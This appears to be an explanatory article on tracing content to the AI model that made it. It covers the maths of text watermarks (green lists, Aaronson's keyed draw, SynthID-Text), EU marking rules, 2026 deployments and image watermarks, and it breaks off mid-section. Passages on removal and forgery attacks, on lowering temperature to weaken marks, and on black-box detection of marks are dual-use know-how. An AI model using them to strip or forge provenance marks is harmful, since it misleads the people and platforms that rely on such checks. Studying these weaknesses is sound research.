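# Tracing Data to the AI Model That Generated It, and Whether a Model's Outputs Can Be Replicated or Forged

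## What it means to trace data to a model

The provenance of a piece of data is where it came from and what happened to it afterwards. In artificial intelligence, a provenance check tests whether a particular model generated or processed a given text, image or recording. The provider is the organisation that runs the model and holds its keys and records. The verifier is whoever runs the check, such as the provider, a newspaper, an examiner or an online platform.

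The verifier often has only the data itself. Text in an email carries no file history, and a screenshot of a picture loses any record in the original file of how the picture was made. People also edit a model's outputs before passing them on. A check's robustness is how much the data can be modified before the check stops detecting it.

### Where the randomness comes in

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model takes in the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

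pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. If a vocabulary had three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 would be about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. It picks the top token if the number is below 0.665, the middle one if it is between 0.665 and 0.91, and the last one otherwise. It then appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. Lowering T to 0.5 would raise the top token's probability to about 87%. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

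The same prompt yields different texts on different runs, unless someone fixes the random numbers used in sampling. A text alone cannot prove its origin. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so without cut-offs that exclude unlikely tokens, a model could in principle produce any text, including a letter that somebody wrote in 1850. A check on the text alone can show only that the text is much more probable under one explanation of its origin than under another.

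A provider can also hide a mark in the draw. It can replace the random numbers with ones that look random but are computed from a secret key, or shift the logits in a pattern set by the key. A verifier with the key can test for the mark. Because the mark depends on the draw, the sampling settings can affect it. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that six older Claude models may not reliably leave a mark when a user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from the default.

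Most image generators start from noise instead. To train a diffusion model, developers take a real picture x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so noise gradually replaces the picture. The network learns to estimate the noise ε from the noisy picture, the value of t and, usually, a caption. To generate a picture, the software starts with a grid of pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the grid, the software subtracts part of that estimate, and the two steps repeat until a picture remains. Many systems work on a compressed version of the image, which another network, the decoder, then expands into pixels. In some procedures, the starting grid is the only source of randomness, so the starting noise, the prompt, the settings and the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) completely determine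 the picture. Other procedures add fresh noise during generation.

### Three claims of rising strength

People who say that data "comes from AI" may mean any of three things, and the evidence they need differs a good deal.

Saying that some AI made a text or image rules out a human writer or an ordinary camera, but it doesn't identify which model made it. A habit of phrasing common to many chatbots could support this claim.

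To show that a specific model generated the data, the evidence must also rule out every other model, including close relatives from the same company and copies trained on the model's outputs. A secret key can do this only if the provider gives each model its own key. If a whole family of models shares one key, a match identifies only the family.

*This model produced exactly this output from a given input.* This claim describes a single event, in which the model's weights produced the output from a specific prompt, settings and random numbers. Someone who claims that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question needs to show this, because a court can learn little from a genuine output if the prompt is in dispute.

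A negative result from a check for one model's mark also provides very little evidence about the weakest claim, because the text may come from another provider's model, or from a model with open weights (weights that anyone can download) and no watermark.

### Four kinds of evidence, two kinds of attack

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the provider deliberately puts into an output. A natural trace is an unintended regularity in a model's outputs, such as a preference for certain words or a faint texture in its pictures. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the two by how they are verified. A verifier can detect a watermark with a key but can only compare natural traces with reference samples, and the conclusions from that comparison are generally probabilistic. Commercial AI detectors rely on natural traces. As CMOtech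 UK reported, Anthropic points out that external detectors have no access to its key and look for patterns in phrasing instead.

Stored records are a third source. A provider can log its outputs and search the log for a disputed text, or keep a compact description of each image that still matches after light edits. It can also attach the record to the file. Content Credentials, an industry standard also known as C2PA, are signed metadata that state how a file was made. The signature shows who vouched for the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but whether the statement was true depends on the signer. Liu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for natural traces, while European regulators use it for stored image descriptions.

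The last kind of evidence comes from re-running the model. A verifier who has the weights, prompt, settings and random numbers can repeat the computation and compare the results. This directly tests the strongest of the three claims. A provider's log can also support that claim, but the verifier has to trust the provider.

An attacker can defeat a check by removal or by forgery, also called spoofing. Removal means changing a model's output so that the check no longer detects it, for example to present a fake photograph as real. Forgery means making data that the model did not generate pass the check, for example to embarrass a provider or to discredit a genuine photograph as AI-made. Liu and colleagues distinguish these adversarial changes from benign ones like ordinary paraphrasing. The distinction matters because error rates measured on data that nobody tampered with give no upper bound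 on the errors a determined attacker can cause.

### Error rates and the base rate

Even without an attacker, a check makes mistakes. Its false-positive rate is the share of data not from the model that the check wrongly attributes to it. Its false-negative rate is the share of the model's own data that the check misses. A verifier with a match in hand needs another number, the chance that the match is right, and this depends on how much of the material comes from the model to begin with. If b is that base rate, d the share of the model's data that the check finds, and f the false-positive rate, then

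share of matches that are right = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 images, of which 1% come from the model, and the check finds 90% of these. It correctly flags 9,000 of the model's 10,000 images. The false alarms come from the other 990,000 images.

| False-positive rate | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90.1% |
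| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |

A check that wrongly matches only one outside image in a hundred therefore reports more false matches than correct ones. Even if it found every one of the model's images, the figure in the lower row would rise only to about 50%. The problem gets worse when the model's images are rarer. If only 1,000 of the million images came from the model, even the stricter check would produce 999 false matches and 900 correct ones.

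Most checks compute a score and report a match if it exceeds a threshold, so a provider can raise the threshold to get fewer false positives but will then miss more true matches. Running many checks also increases the chance of a false match. If a verifier runs twenty providers' detectors on one human-written text, and each has a false-positive rate of 0.1% with independent errors, the chance of at least one false match is about 2%.

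### Involvement and authorship

A correct match can still mislead, because "generated by" covers very different cases. The phrase fits a poem that a model writes from a one-line prompt better than an essay that a person writes and asks a model to correct for commas. A chatbot asked to do this usually writes the whole essay out again, token by token, so mechanically every word of the corrected version is model output, including the thousands that the person chose. A watermark that works through the random draw of each token can therefore end up in prose whose ideas and wording are almost entirely human. The watermark would be weaker where the model puts nearly all the probability on copying the original word, because the draw then has little room for a pattern. Light proofreading should therefore leave a fainter mark than translation, where many wordings would do.

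Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the mark as a way to determine the likelihood that Claude "was involved in writing the text". The company's help page adds that Claude may not be the original author, since people use it to proofread, translate, summarise or convert files. A mark is therefore evidence of involvement, but establishing authorship requires other evidence, such as drafts or a version history. Text can also lack a mark even though its ideas came from a model, as when a student rewrites a model's argument from scratch.

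The European Union's AI Act obliges providers to mark AI output, so regulators have had to decide the same cases. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the input, and consider whether the content's meaning, style or intent has changed. Grammar correction and translation are exempt, but summaries must be marked, as must paraphrases that go beyond minor polishing. Content that mixes human and AI material can still fall under the duty. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

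For photographs, the Commission exempts minor cropping, small colour corrections, and the removal of dust spots and red-eye from marking. Swapping a face requires a mark, and so does removing a person if that changes the picture's meaning. Even colourising a black-and-white picture counts as a minor alteration, although no camera recorded those colours.

The legal test therefore depends on whether a model changed the meaning of the material, while a technical check depends on the tokens or pixels. Anthropic watermarks all text that supported models generate, so an essay that a model only proofread may carry a mark the law never required. Similarly, an editing tool that compresses a photograph, alters one corner and decodes the whole can change every pixel, and a check may then flag the entire image. A verifier who finds a mark knows that a model processed the material but still has to find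 out what the model did.

### The European marking duty

These distinctions have mattered in practice since 2 August 2026, when Article 50(2) of the AI Act began requiring providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. That grace period has now ended, as Jarovsky (2026) noted on the day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, while the cap for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the two. The duty does not cover source code, single words or messages that pass only between machines.

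The technical detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June. Signing is voluntary, but providers who don't sign have to prove by other means that they comply. The Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July.

Signatories generally commit to marking images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Loose text, as in a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough, and passages under 200 tokens need no watermark. Logs and stored descriptions are optional and cannot satisfy the requirements on their own. Detection from natural traces is also optional, because the drafters did not consider it mature enough.

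The legal duty is to make the weakest of the three claims checkable, which is that AI generated or manipulated the content. In practice, each provider's detector tests for that provider's own marks, so checking whether any AI was involved means consulting many detectors. Signatories to the Code have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier, for instance with a shared detection service or a public signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use. The Code encourages them to record the name of the system and the provider, and they may add the model's version. It has no general commitment to keep prompts, and without the prompt nobody can confirm what a model produced from a given input.

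Signatories must offer detection for free, though smaller providers may charge heavy users. They may also limit detectors for loose text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results are less reliable and could mislead. Anthropic currently restricts its text detector to a private preview for eligible organisations and some enterprise customers, so the general public cannot yet use it to check whether an email came from Claude. Anyone can check a file's Content Credentials.

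Under the European Commission's Code, marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and, for text, word substitutions, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks, including attempts to remove a mark or copy it onto other content. These requirements apply only "to the extent technically feasible". That qualification matters because Anthropic lists heavy editing, paraphrase and translation among the reasons a Claude text may show no detectable mark. The Code gives no numbers for robustness, and it calls for low error rates without setting a maximum for false positives, although the difference between 0.1% and 1% can determine whether most matches are right. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks against internal benchmarks and industry best practice.

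## Watermarks in generated text

The European Commission's Code leaves the design of a text watermark to the provider, but the best-known designs share one structure. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three parts. A seed generator combines the secret key with the last few tokens to compute a number, the seed. A sampling algorithm uses the seed to choose the next token. Later, a scoring function measures how closely a text's tokens agree with their seeds.

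Anyone with the key can recompute the seeds without the prompt or the model, because the tokens that determine each seed are in the text itself. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) accordingly define a detector as a function that takes only the key and the text and outputs 0 or 1. If someone copies a paragraph out of a long answer, the verifier can still recompute the seeds for all but its first few tokens. The software computes the seeds with a pseudorandom function, a formula whose outputs nobody can feasibly tell from random numbers without the key.

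### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that shuffles the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token is generated. The software computes the seed for the shuffle from the key and the preceding token, so a word that is green after "the" may be red after "a". The green list contains a share γ of all tokens, often half.

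In the simplest version the model may never choose a red token. This works badly when only one continuation makes sense. After "Barack" the model almost always writes "Obama", and if "Obama" happens to be red, the text goes wrong. The usual version therefore adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and then applies the softmax. If P is the total probability that the model gave to green tokens, the new probability of token k is

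pₖ · e^δ / (P · e^δ + 1 − P) if k is green,

pₖ / (P · e^δ + 1 − P) if k is red.

With δ = 2, the bonus multiplies a green word's odds against a red word by e^δ, or about 7.4. If the two words are equally likely, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the red word starts at 99% and the green word at 1%, the red word's probability falls only to 93%. The bonus has the most effect when several words have similar probabilities.

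To test a text, the verifier recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. Someone who doesn't know the key will hit the green list with a share γ of their tokens on average. For G green tokens among T, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the count expected by chance. With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If a text contains 130, z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, so this text narrowly counts as marked. About three in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed that threshold.

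That error rate applies only when the tokens provide independent evidence, and repeated pairs of tokens don't. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from a single random assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend that the detector count each repeated pair only once.

Green lists also change the model's average behaviour. If the words with probabilities of 99% and 1% in the earlier example are each independently green or red with equal chance, the rare word's probability, averaged over the four cases, rises from 1% to about 2.3%. An unlikely word gains more probability when it is green than it loses when it is red, so over many keys the model picks unlikely words more often than it did before. The next two designs avoid this.

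### Aaronson's keyed draw

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, presented his proposal in November 2022, while he was working at OpenAI. His scheme leaves the probabilities alone and replaces the random numbers behind the draw. For every token i in the vocabulary, the software computes a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 from the key and the last few tokens. It then picks the token with the largest value of

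rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. Suppose that "large" has a probability of 0.8 and "big" 0.2, and that the key yields 0.5 for "large" and 0.9 for "big". Then "large" gets 0.5^1.25 = 0.42 and "big" gets 0.9^5 = 0.59, so the software writes "big". The exponent handicaps unlikely words, which win only if their random number is very close to 1.

Averaged over keys, the handicap leaves each token's probability unchanged. *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method* (Fu, 2024) proves that the rule is essentially the Gumbel-max trick, a standard way of sampling from a distribution. If rᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate pᵢ, and the rule picks the token with the shortest wait. Among independent events with rates p₁, p₂ and so on, event i comes first with probability pᵢ divided by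 the sum of the rates. The rates here are probabilities that add up to 1, so token i wins with probability pᵢ, and "large" still appears 80% of the time on average.

The verifier recomputes r for each token in the text. As *MirrorMark* (2026) restates the test, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text but tend to be closer to 1 in marked text. When the model chooses between two equally likely words, it picks the one with the larger r, which averages 2/3. The usual score adds up ln(1/(1 − r)) over all tokens. Each token adds 1 on average in unmarked text, with a standard deviation of 1, and 1.5 in marked text wherever the model chose between two equally likely words. Over a hundred such choices, marked text would score about 150 and unmarked text about 100 with a standard deviation of 10, a gap of five standard deviations. Real text has many positions where the model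 has no choice, and Aaronson reported that a prototype by the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner needed a few hundred tokens for a reasonable signal.

Given the same key, preceding tokens and probabilities, the rule always picks the same token. As a side effect, a user who asks the same question twice may get the same answer both times.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues introduced in *Nature*, chooses each token through a knockout tournament.

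1. The software computes a seed from the key and the last four tokens.
2. The seed gives every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round, like a series of fair coin flips.
3. The software draws candidates from the model's own probabilities. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates, and the same word can enter several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair the word with the higher score for that round advances, and a coin flip settles ties.
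5. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

Take a single round and two equally likely words, A and B. The software draws two candidates, so both are A a quarter of the time, both are B a quarter of the time, and half the time there is one of each. If A has score 1 and B has score 0, B can win only when both candidates are B. A therefore wins with probability 75%. The key produces each of the four score combinations equally often:

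| Score of A | Score of B | Chance that A wins | Chance that B wins | Winner's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 75% | 0.75 |
| Average over keys | | 50% | 50% | 0.625 |

A word chosen without the key would have an average score of 0.5. The tournament raises this to 0.625 while keeping each word's probability at one half. If the model allows only one word, both candidates are that word, so the average stays at 0.5.

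The same holds for any probabilities. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the effect of one round as

new p(w) = p(w) · (1 + g(w) − r)

where g(w) is the word's score and r the total probability of all words with score 1. The average of g(w) over keys equals the average of r, so the bracket averages 1 and the word keeps its probability. The formula also saves a lot of work. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, which would need more than a billion candidates for each token, but software can apply the formula 30 times and draw once.

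Later rounds add less evidence than earlier ones. In the example, the first round leaves the words at 75% and 25% whenever their scores differ, which leaves less choice for the second round, so the winner's expected score falls from 0.625 in the first round to 0.609 in the second. After enough rounds, one word has nearly all the probability, and the remaining scores are close to chance. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this decline affects every existing layered watermark that preserves the model's average probabilities, and proposes making each layer weaker so that later layers keep more signal.

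### How the detector adds up the scores

The simplest SynthID-Text detector averages all the scores in a text, m rounds for each of T tokens, and compares the result with a threshold. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, derive that threshold from a normal approximation. For a false-positive rate of 1% it is

0.5 + 2.33 / (2√(mT))

With 30 rounds and 200 tokens this comes to 0.515, so a text that scores only slightly above one half already counts as marked.

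Their main result is that adding rounds helps this detector only up to a point. As rounds are added, the share of marked texts it finds rises, then falls toward the false-positive rate. Detection peaks when the tournament has left the model no choice at any position. Further rounds only add random values to the average, which dilutes the evidence from the early rounds. Dathathri and colleagues had already seen this pattern in experiments, and the new analysis explains it. The analysis relies on approximations, but the mechanism is the same as in the two-word example.

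Two remedies besides using fewer rounds are a weighted average that gives the early rounds more influence and a Bayesian detector that learns from examples of marked and unmarked text how much each score should count. Omidi and colleagues prove that extra rounds never reduce the Bayesian detector's detection rate, although the gains eventually stop and each round adds computation. They also show that when scores are either 0 or 1, detection is best if both are equally likely, which is SynthID-Text's default.

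The Bayesian detector is harder to defend in a dispute than the plain count of ones. It estimates the probability that a text is marked, but *TextSeal* (2026) points out that no threshold on this estimate comes with a guarantee of at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents. A provider could estimate the error rate on a large collection of human texts, but the result would hold only for similar texts. The count of ones allows such a guarantee if the scores are independent, because in unmarked text it then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of fair coin flips. A school deciding whether to accuse a student may value that guarantee more than a somewhat higher detection rate.

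### Short and predictable texts

All these scores depend on two things, the length of the text and how much choice the model had while writing it.

For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the text's length. If 65% of tokens are green, z is 2.1 after 50 tokens, 4.2 after 200 and 8.5 after 800. If the excess share of green tokens falls by half, the verifier needs four times as much text to reach the same z.

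The amount of choice is the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities. For a SynthID-Text round, the relevant quantity is the collision probability C, the chance that two independent draws give the same word, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities. The chosen word's expected score is then

(3 − C) / 4

Two equally likely words have C = 0.5, which gives the 0.625 in the table. Ten equally likely words give 0.725. Two words with probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.505, barely above chance.

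Temperature affects the expected score through the same formula. For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the expected score is 0.622 at a temperature of 1 and 0.559 at 0.5. The excess over chance falls by about half, so a user can make the watermark much weaker by lowering the temperature, without editing the text.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove a similar relation for green lists. They define the spike entropy of a distribution as

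S = Σₖ pₖ / (1 + c·pₖ)

where c is a constant that depends on γ and δ. The expected number of green tokens is at least proportional to the average of S over the text, and when the model is certain of every token, the bound falls to γT, which is pure chance. They tested this by generating about 500 news-like texts of 200 tokens each with the open model OPT-1.3B, at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The average text contained 159.5 green tokens, and the threshold of z = 4 caught 98.4% of the texts. Among the three quarters with the highest spike entropy, it caught all of them. The misses typically involved passages that the model had memorised and reproduced nearly word for word.

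This is why factual text carries little signal. Anthropic notes that only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". For the same reason, it expects code, apart from comments, to carry less of a mark than prose. Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, argues instead that most code has plenty of entropy, since a programmer can choose variable names and spacing, and write c=a+b or c=b+a. Both can be right about different code. The mark depends on whether the model gave more than one option a significant probability, so a model that always names its loop counter "i" leaves no mark there, even if many other names would have worked.

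Dathathri and colleagues add that larger models tend to have lower entropy in their next-token predictions, and that training on human feedback can reduce it further, so watermarks may be weaker in text from better models. Detection rates measured on OPT-1.3B, a small model that predates ChatGPT, are probably higher than a green list of the same strength would achieve on a current chatbot.

The published tests of SynthID-Text used Google's open model Gemma 7B and questions from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Omidi and colleagues report that it detected 85% of 400-token answers at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 73% for the best earlier method. Among schemes that preserve average probabilities, Dathathri and colleagues chose Aaronson's Gumbel rule as the baseline. They found that SynthID-Text's advantage over this rule was larger at low entropy and mostly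 disappeared at high entropy. They also describe a detector that can return no verdict when the score is close to the threshold, which reduces errors on the texts it does classify.

### Distortion-free and undetectable

Researchers have used "distortion-free" in several senses, which Dathathri and colleagues sort from weakest to strongest.

- *For a single token:* averaged over all seeds, each word has the same probability as it would without the mark.
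- *For a whole text:* averaged over all keys, every possible text has the same probability as it would without the mark.
- *For several texts:* the same is true of the joint probability of a series of responses.

The Gumbel rule and the two-candidate tournament meet the single-token definition, as the calculations above show. They don't automatically meet the others, because if the same four tokens occur twice in a text, the seed is the same and the watermark favours the same next word both times. Each choice has the right probability, but the two choices are not independent, and in bad cases the text falls into a loop. SynthID-Text avoids this by switching off the watermark whenever a window of tokens recurs within a response. This makes it distortion-free for a whole text but loses some of the watermark's signal.

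Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) requires a watermark to preserve the distribution of the whole text, at least up to some maximum length. It argues that green lists and Aaronson's original scheme both fail this requirement because they systematically bias the output.

"Undetectable" is a much stronger property. A watermark is undetectable if no efficient test without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one, even when the tester may send many prompts of their choice and study all the answers. Formally, for every efficient test D, the difference

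| Pr[D reports a mark, given the unmarked model] − Pr[D reports a mark, given the marked model with a random key] |

must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any power of the key length. The provider can still detect the mark, since it has the key. An undetectable mark also cannot cause any loss of quality that an efficient test could notice, because the loss would itself reveal the mark.

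A distortion-free watermark is not necessarily undetectable, because its guarantee holds only on average over keys, and a provider may use one key for months. Suppose a tester sends the same request 1,000 times, and at one point the model chooses between two equally likely words after the same four tokens. An unmarked model writes each word 500 times, give or take 16. In a model with a one-round tournament, the key and those four tokens fix each word's score, and if the scores differ, the split is about 750 to 250. Another key might favour the other word, so the average over keys is still even, but the tester sees only text generated with the key in use.

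*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) turned this idea into a statistical test and applied it to SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B. The median p-value over 100 runs was 0.000, so the test reliably found the mark without the key. According to Aaronson, the cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir improved his scheme so that marked text is truly indistinguishable from unmarked text. Their method leaves the start of each response unmarked until it contains enough randomness that the same opening will practically never recur. It then derives seeds from that opening, so repeated requests won't share a seed in practice. But because the seeds depend on a long stretch of text, an edit there can spoil the mark.

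A model may have a watermark that a test fails to detect. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried the published test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. In this test, the model has to copy a phrase that ends in a run of digits and then choose one of four words. If a watermark computes its seeds from the digits, changing the digits should change the favoured word in the same way across different phrases. The test found no watermark in any of ten configurations. Experiments on an open model gave a possible reason. If the watermarking software treats text in the prompt as already seen, it switches off the watermark where the test measures, even though the rest of the answer is watermarked.

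Desyatirikov then had the models assemble a forty-digit number themselves, so that the text was new. On Fable, the probability of the favoured word varied by 0.57 depending on the last digit, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 on two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. Under the planned criteria, the result was still "inconclusive", because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some digits than others. An unwatermarked open model also showed about the same variation. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic began watermarking the two comparison models and one of them developed a shift of the same size with no refusals. This favours a real watermark, but finding it required thousands of requests and a lucky before-and-after comparison.

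### Effects on quality

Dathathri and colleagues used live traffic in Google's Gemini chatbot to test whether users notice the watermark. They sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

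Random assignment makes this a strong test of the average effect, but a weaker test of specific effects, because few users rate an answer and a click reflects their overall impression. A small loss in an uncommon task, such as rhymed verse, might not be visible in the average. In a smaller, more detailed study, human raters compared marked and unmarked answers from Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The mark also adds little delay. A 30-round tournament increased Gemma 7B's time per token by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

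Some writers object to watermarks on principle. When the blogger John Gruber called Anthropic's mark an adulteration of Claude's prose, Aaronson replied that there was no original to adulterate, only probabilities from which the software has to draw some text. His reply is sound for a single answer from a distortion-free scheme, but it doesn't address the variety of answers across many requests. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that SynthID-Text, in the configuration they tested, makes responses to the same prompt more alike, so someone who asks for a bakery name in twenty separate requests may get fewer different names than without the watermark.

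SynthID-Text can also let more than two candidates compete in each match, which strengthens the watermark but gives up the guarantee. When both methods reduced text quality equally, this setting made considerably more 200-token texts detectable than green lists did.

### Deployment as of December 2026

Google was the first to use a text watermark at scale, and has marked responses in the Gemini app with SynthID-Text since 2024. At first it did not mark text that developers generated through Gemini's API. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* found no sign of the watermark when it tested Gemini 1.5 Flash through the API, which matched Google's account. By August 2026, Aaronson described the watermark as present in all Gemini text models. Google restricts access to the detector, and Aaronson complains that this makes it of little use to colleagues who want to check student essays.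 *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) notes that Gemini's interface gave the detection result only as a yes or no, without the underlying score. Google has also published the watermarking method, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* explains how developers can add it to open models with their own keys.

Anthropic describes Claude's watermark as "a version of the SynthID-Text approach" but hasn't published its settings. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* explains it with seeds based on the four preceding words, which resembles Google's published setting, but Anthropic says only "a few words". Desyatirikov could not find out how often the keys change.

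Anthropic began with new models in August 2026 and then added older ones. In late September its list still showed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as unmarked, and by 8 November both had the mark. By early December the list from Anthropic covered 19 models:

- Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2
- Opus 3, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5
- Sonnet 4.5, 4.6, 5 and 5.5
- Haiku 4.5 and 5.5

The six older models whose mark may fail at non-default sampling settings are Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. The published scheme, SynthID-Text, does not require this limit. It works with any settings that leave the model some choice of token, and the signal disappears entirely only at a temperature of zero or with a cut-off that leaves a single token. The limit therefore probably comes from how Anthropic added the mark to these models. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it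 has no lasting way to restrict it to Europe. The detector is still in private preview.

OpenAI had a working prototype of Aaronson's scheme in 2022 but did not release it. Aaronson says that its leadership worried about customers leaving for a chatbot without a watermark. An obligation on every provider in the European market largely removes that worry there. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" alternatives such as SynthID-Text, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Sharma (2026) reported in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that the company planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU over the following weeks. API customers can opt in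 anywhere in the world. Researchers will get access to the detector first.

OpenAI reports that its detector identifies about 80% of unedited 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The detector therefore misses about one passage in five at the length where the European Commission's Code begins to require a mark. If 1% of the passages that a verifier checks come from the model, only about 45% of the matches would be correct. The detector would do better on longer passages.

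## Watermarks in images, video and audio

An image has far more room for a hidden mark than a paragraph of text. A 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixels, and nobody notices if the brightness of each one changes by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A provider can therefore add the mark after the model has finished the image. With a diffusion model, the provider can also put the mark in the random noise from which generation starts, and then generate the image as usual.

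### Changing the finished picture

A simple scheme shows why tiny changes are enough to make a watermark detectable. Suppose the key fixes a random pattern of +1 and −1, one value per pixel, and the provider adds this pattern to the brightness of a picture with 262,144 pixels. The verifier subtracts the average brightness, multiplies each pixel by its pattern value and adds up the results. The pattern contributes 262,144 to the total. The picture itself contributes a random amount, which has a standard deviation of 50 × √262,144, or 25,600, if the picture's brightness has a standard deviation of 50. A marked picture therefore scores about ten standard deviations above an unmarked one. A crop that leaves a quarter of the pixels still scores about five, as long as the verifier can line up the pattern. Rotating the picture by a few degrees misaligns almost every pixel, and the score falls to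 the level expected by chance.

Google DeepMind's image watermark replaces the fixed pattern with two neural networks. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe an encoder that takes any finished picture and returns a nearly identical marked copy, and a decoder that scores whether a picture has the mark. (This decoder has nothing to do with the one inside an image generator.) Developers train the two together:

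1. The encoder marks a training picture.
2. The software applies a random edit, such as a crop, compression or added noise, to the marked copy, and does the same to unmarked pictures.
3. The decoder scores the edited pictures, and the software measures how wrong the scores are.
4. The software adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the error.

In symbols, training looks for the encoder f and the decoder g that minimise the average of

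ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where x is a picture, τ a random edit, and ℓ a penalty for a wrong answer (+1 means marked and −1 unmarked). The condition keeps the perceptible difference d between the original and the marked copy below a limit ε.

The simulated edits make the mark robust because a signal that they damage causes errors in step 3, and the next adjustment changes the encoder to reduce those errors. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so the signal moves towards coarser patterns. Cropping removes part of the picture, so the signal tends to become repeated across it. The decoder also learns what compressed but unmarked pictures look like, which makes it less likely to mistake compression damage for a mark.

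This protects the mark only on average, and mainly against edits similar to those in training. Gowal and colleagues note that researchers still don't understand well how networks generalise from one edit to another, so they compiled 30 common kinds of edit by hand, including small rotations and flips that earlier work had often left out. Across random edits of these kinds, SynthID-O, the version for partner companies, detected 99.98% of marked images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

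### From a score to a verdict

To decide whether a score is high enough, Gowal and colleagues compare it with the scores of n pictures that they know to be unmarked:

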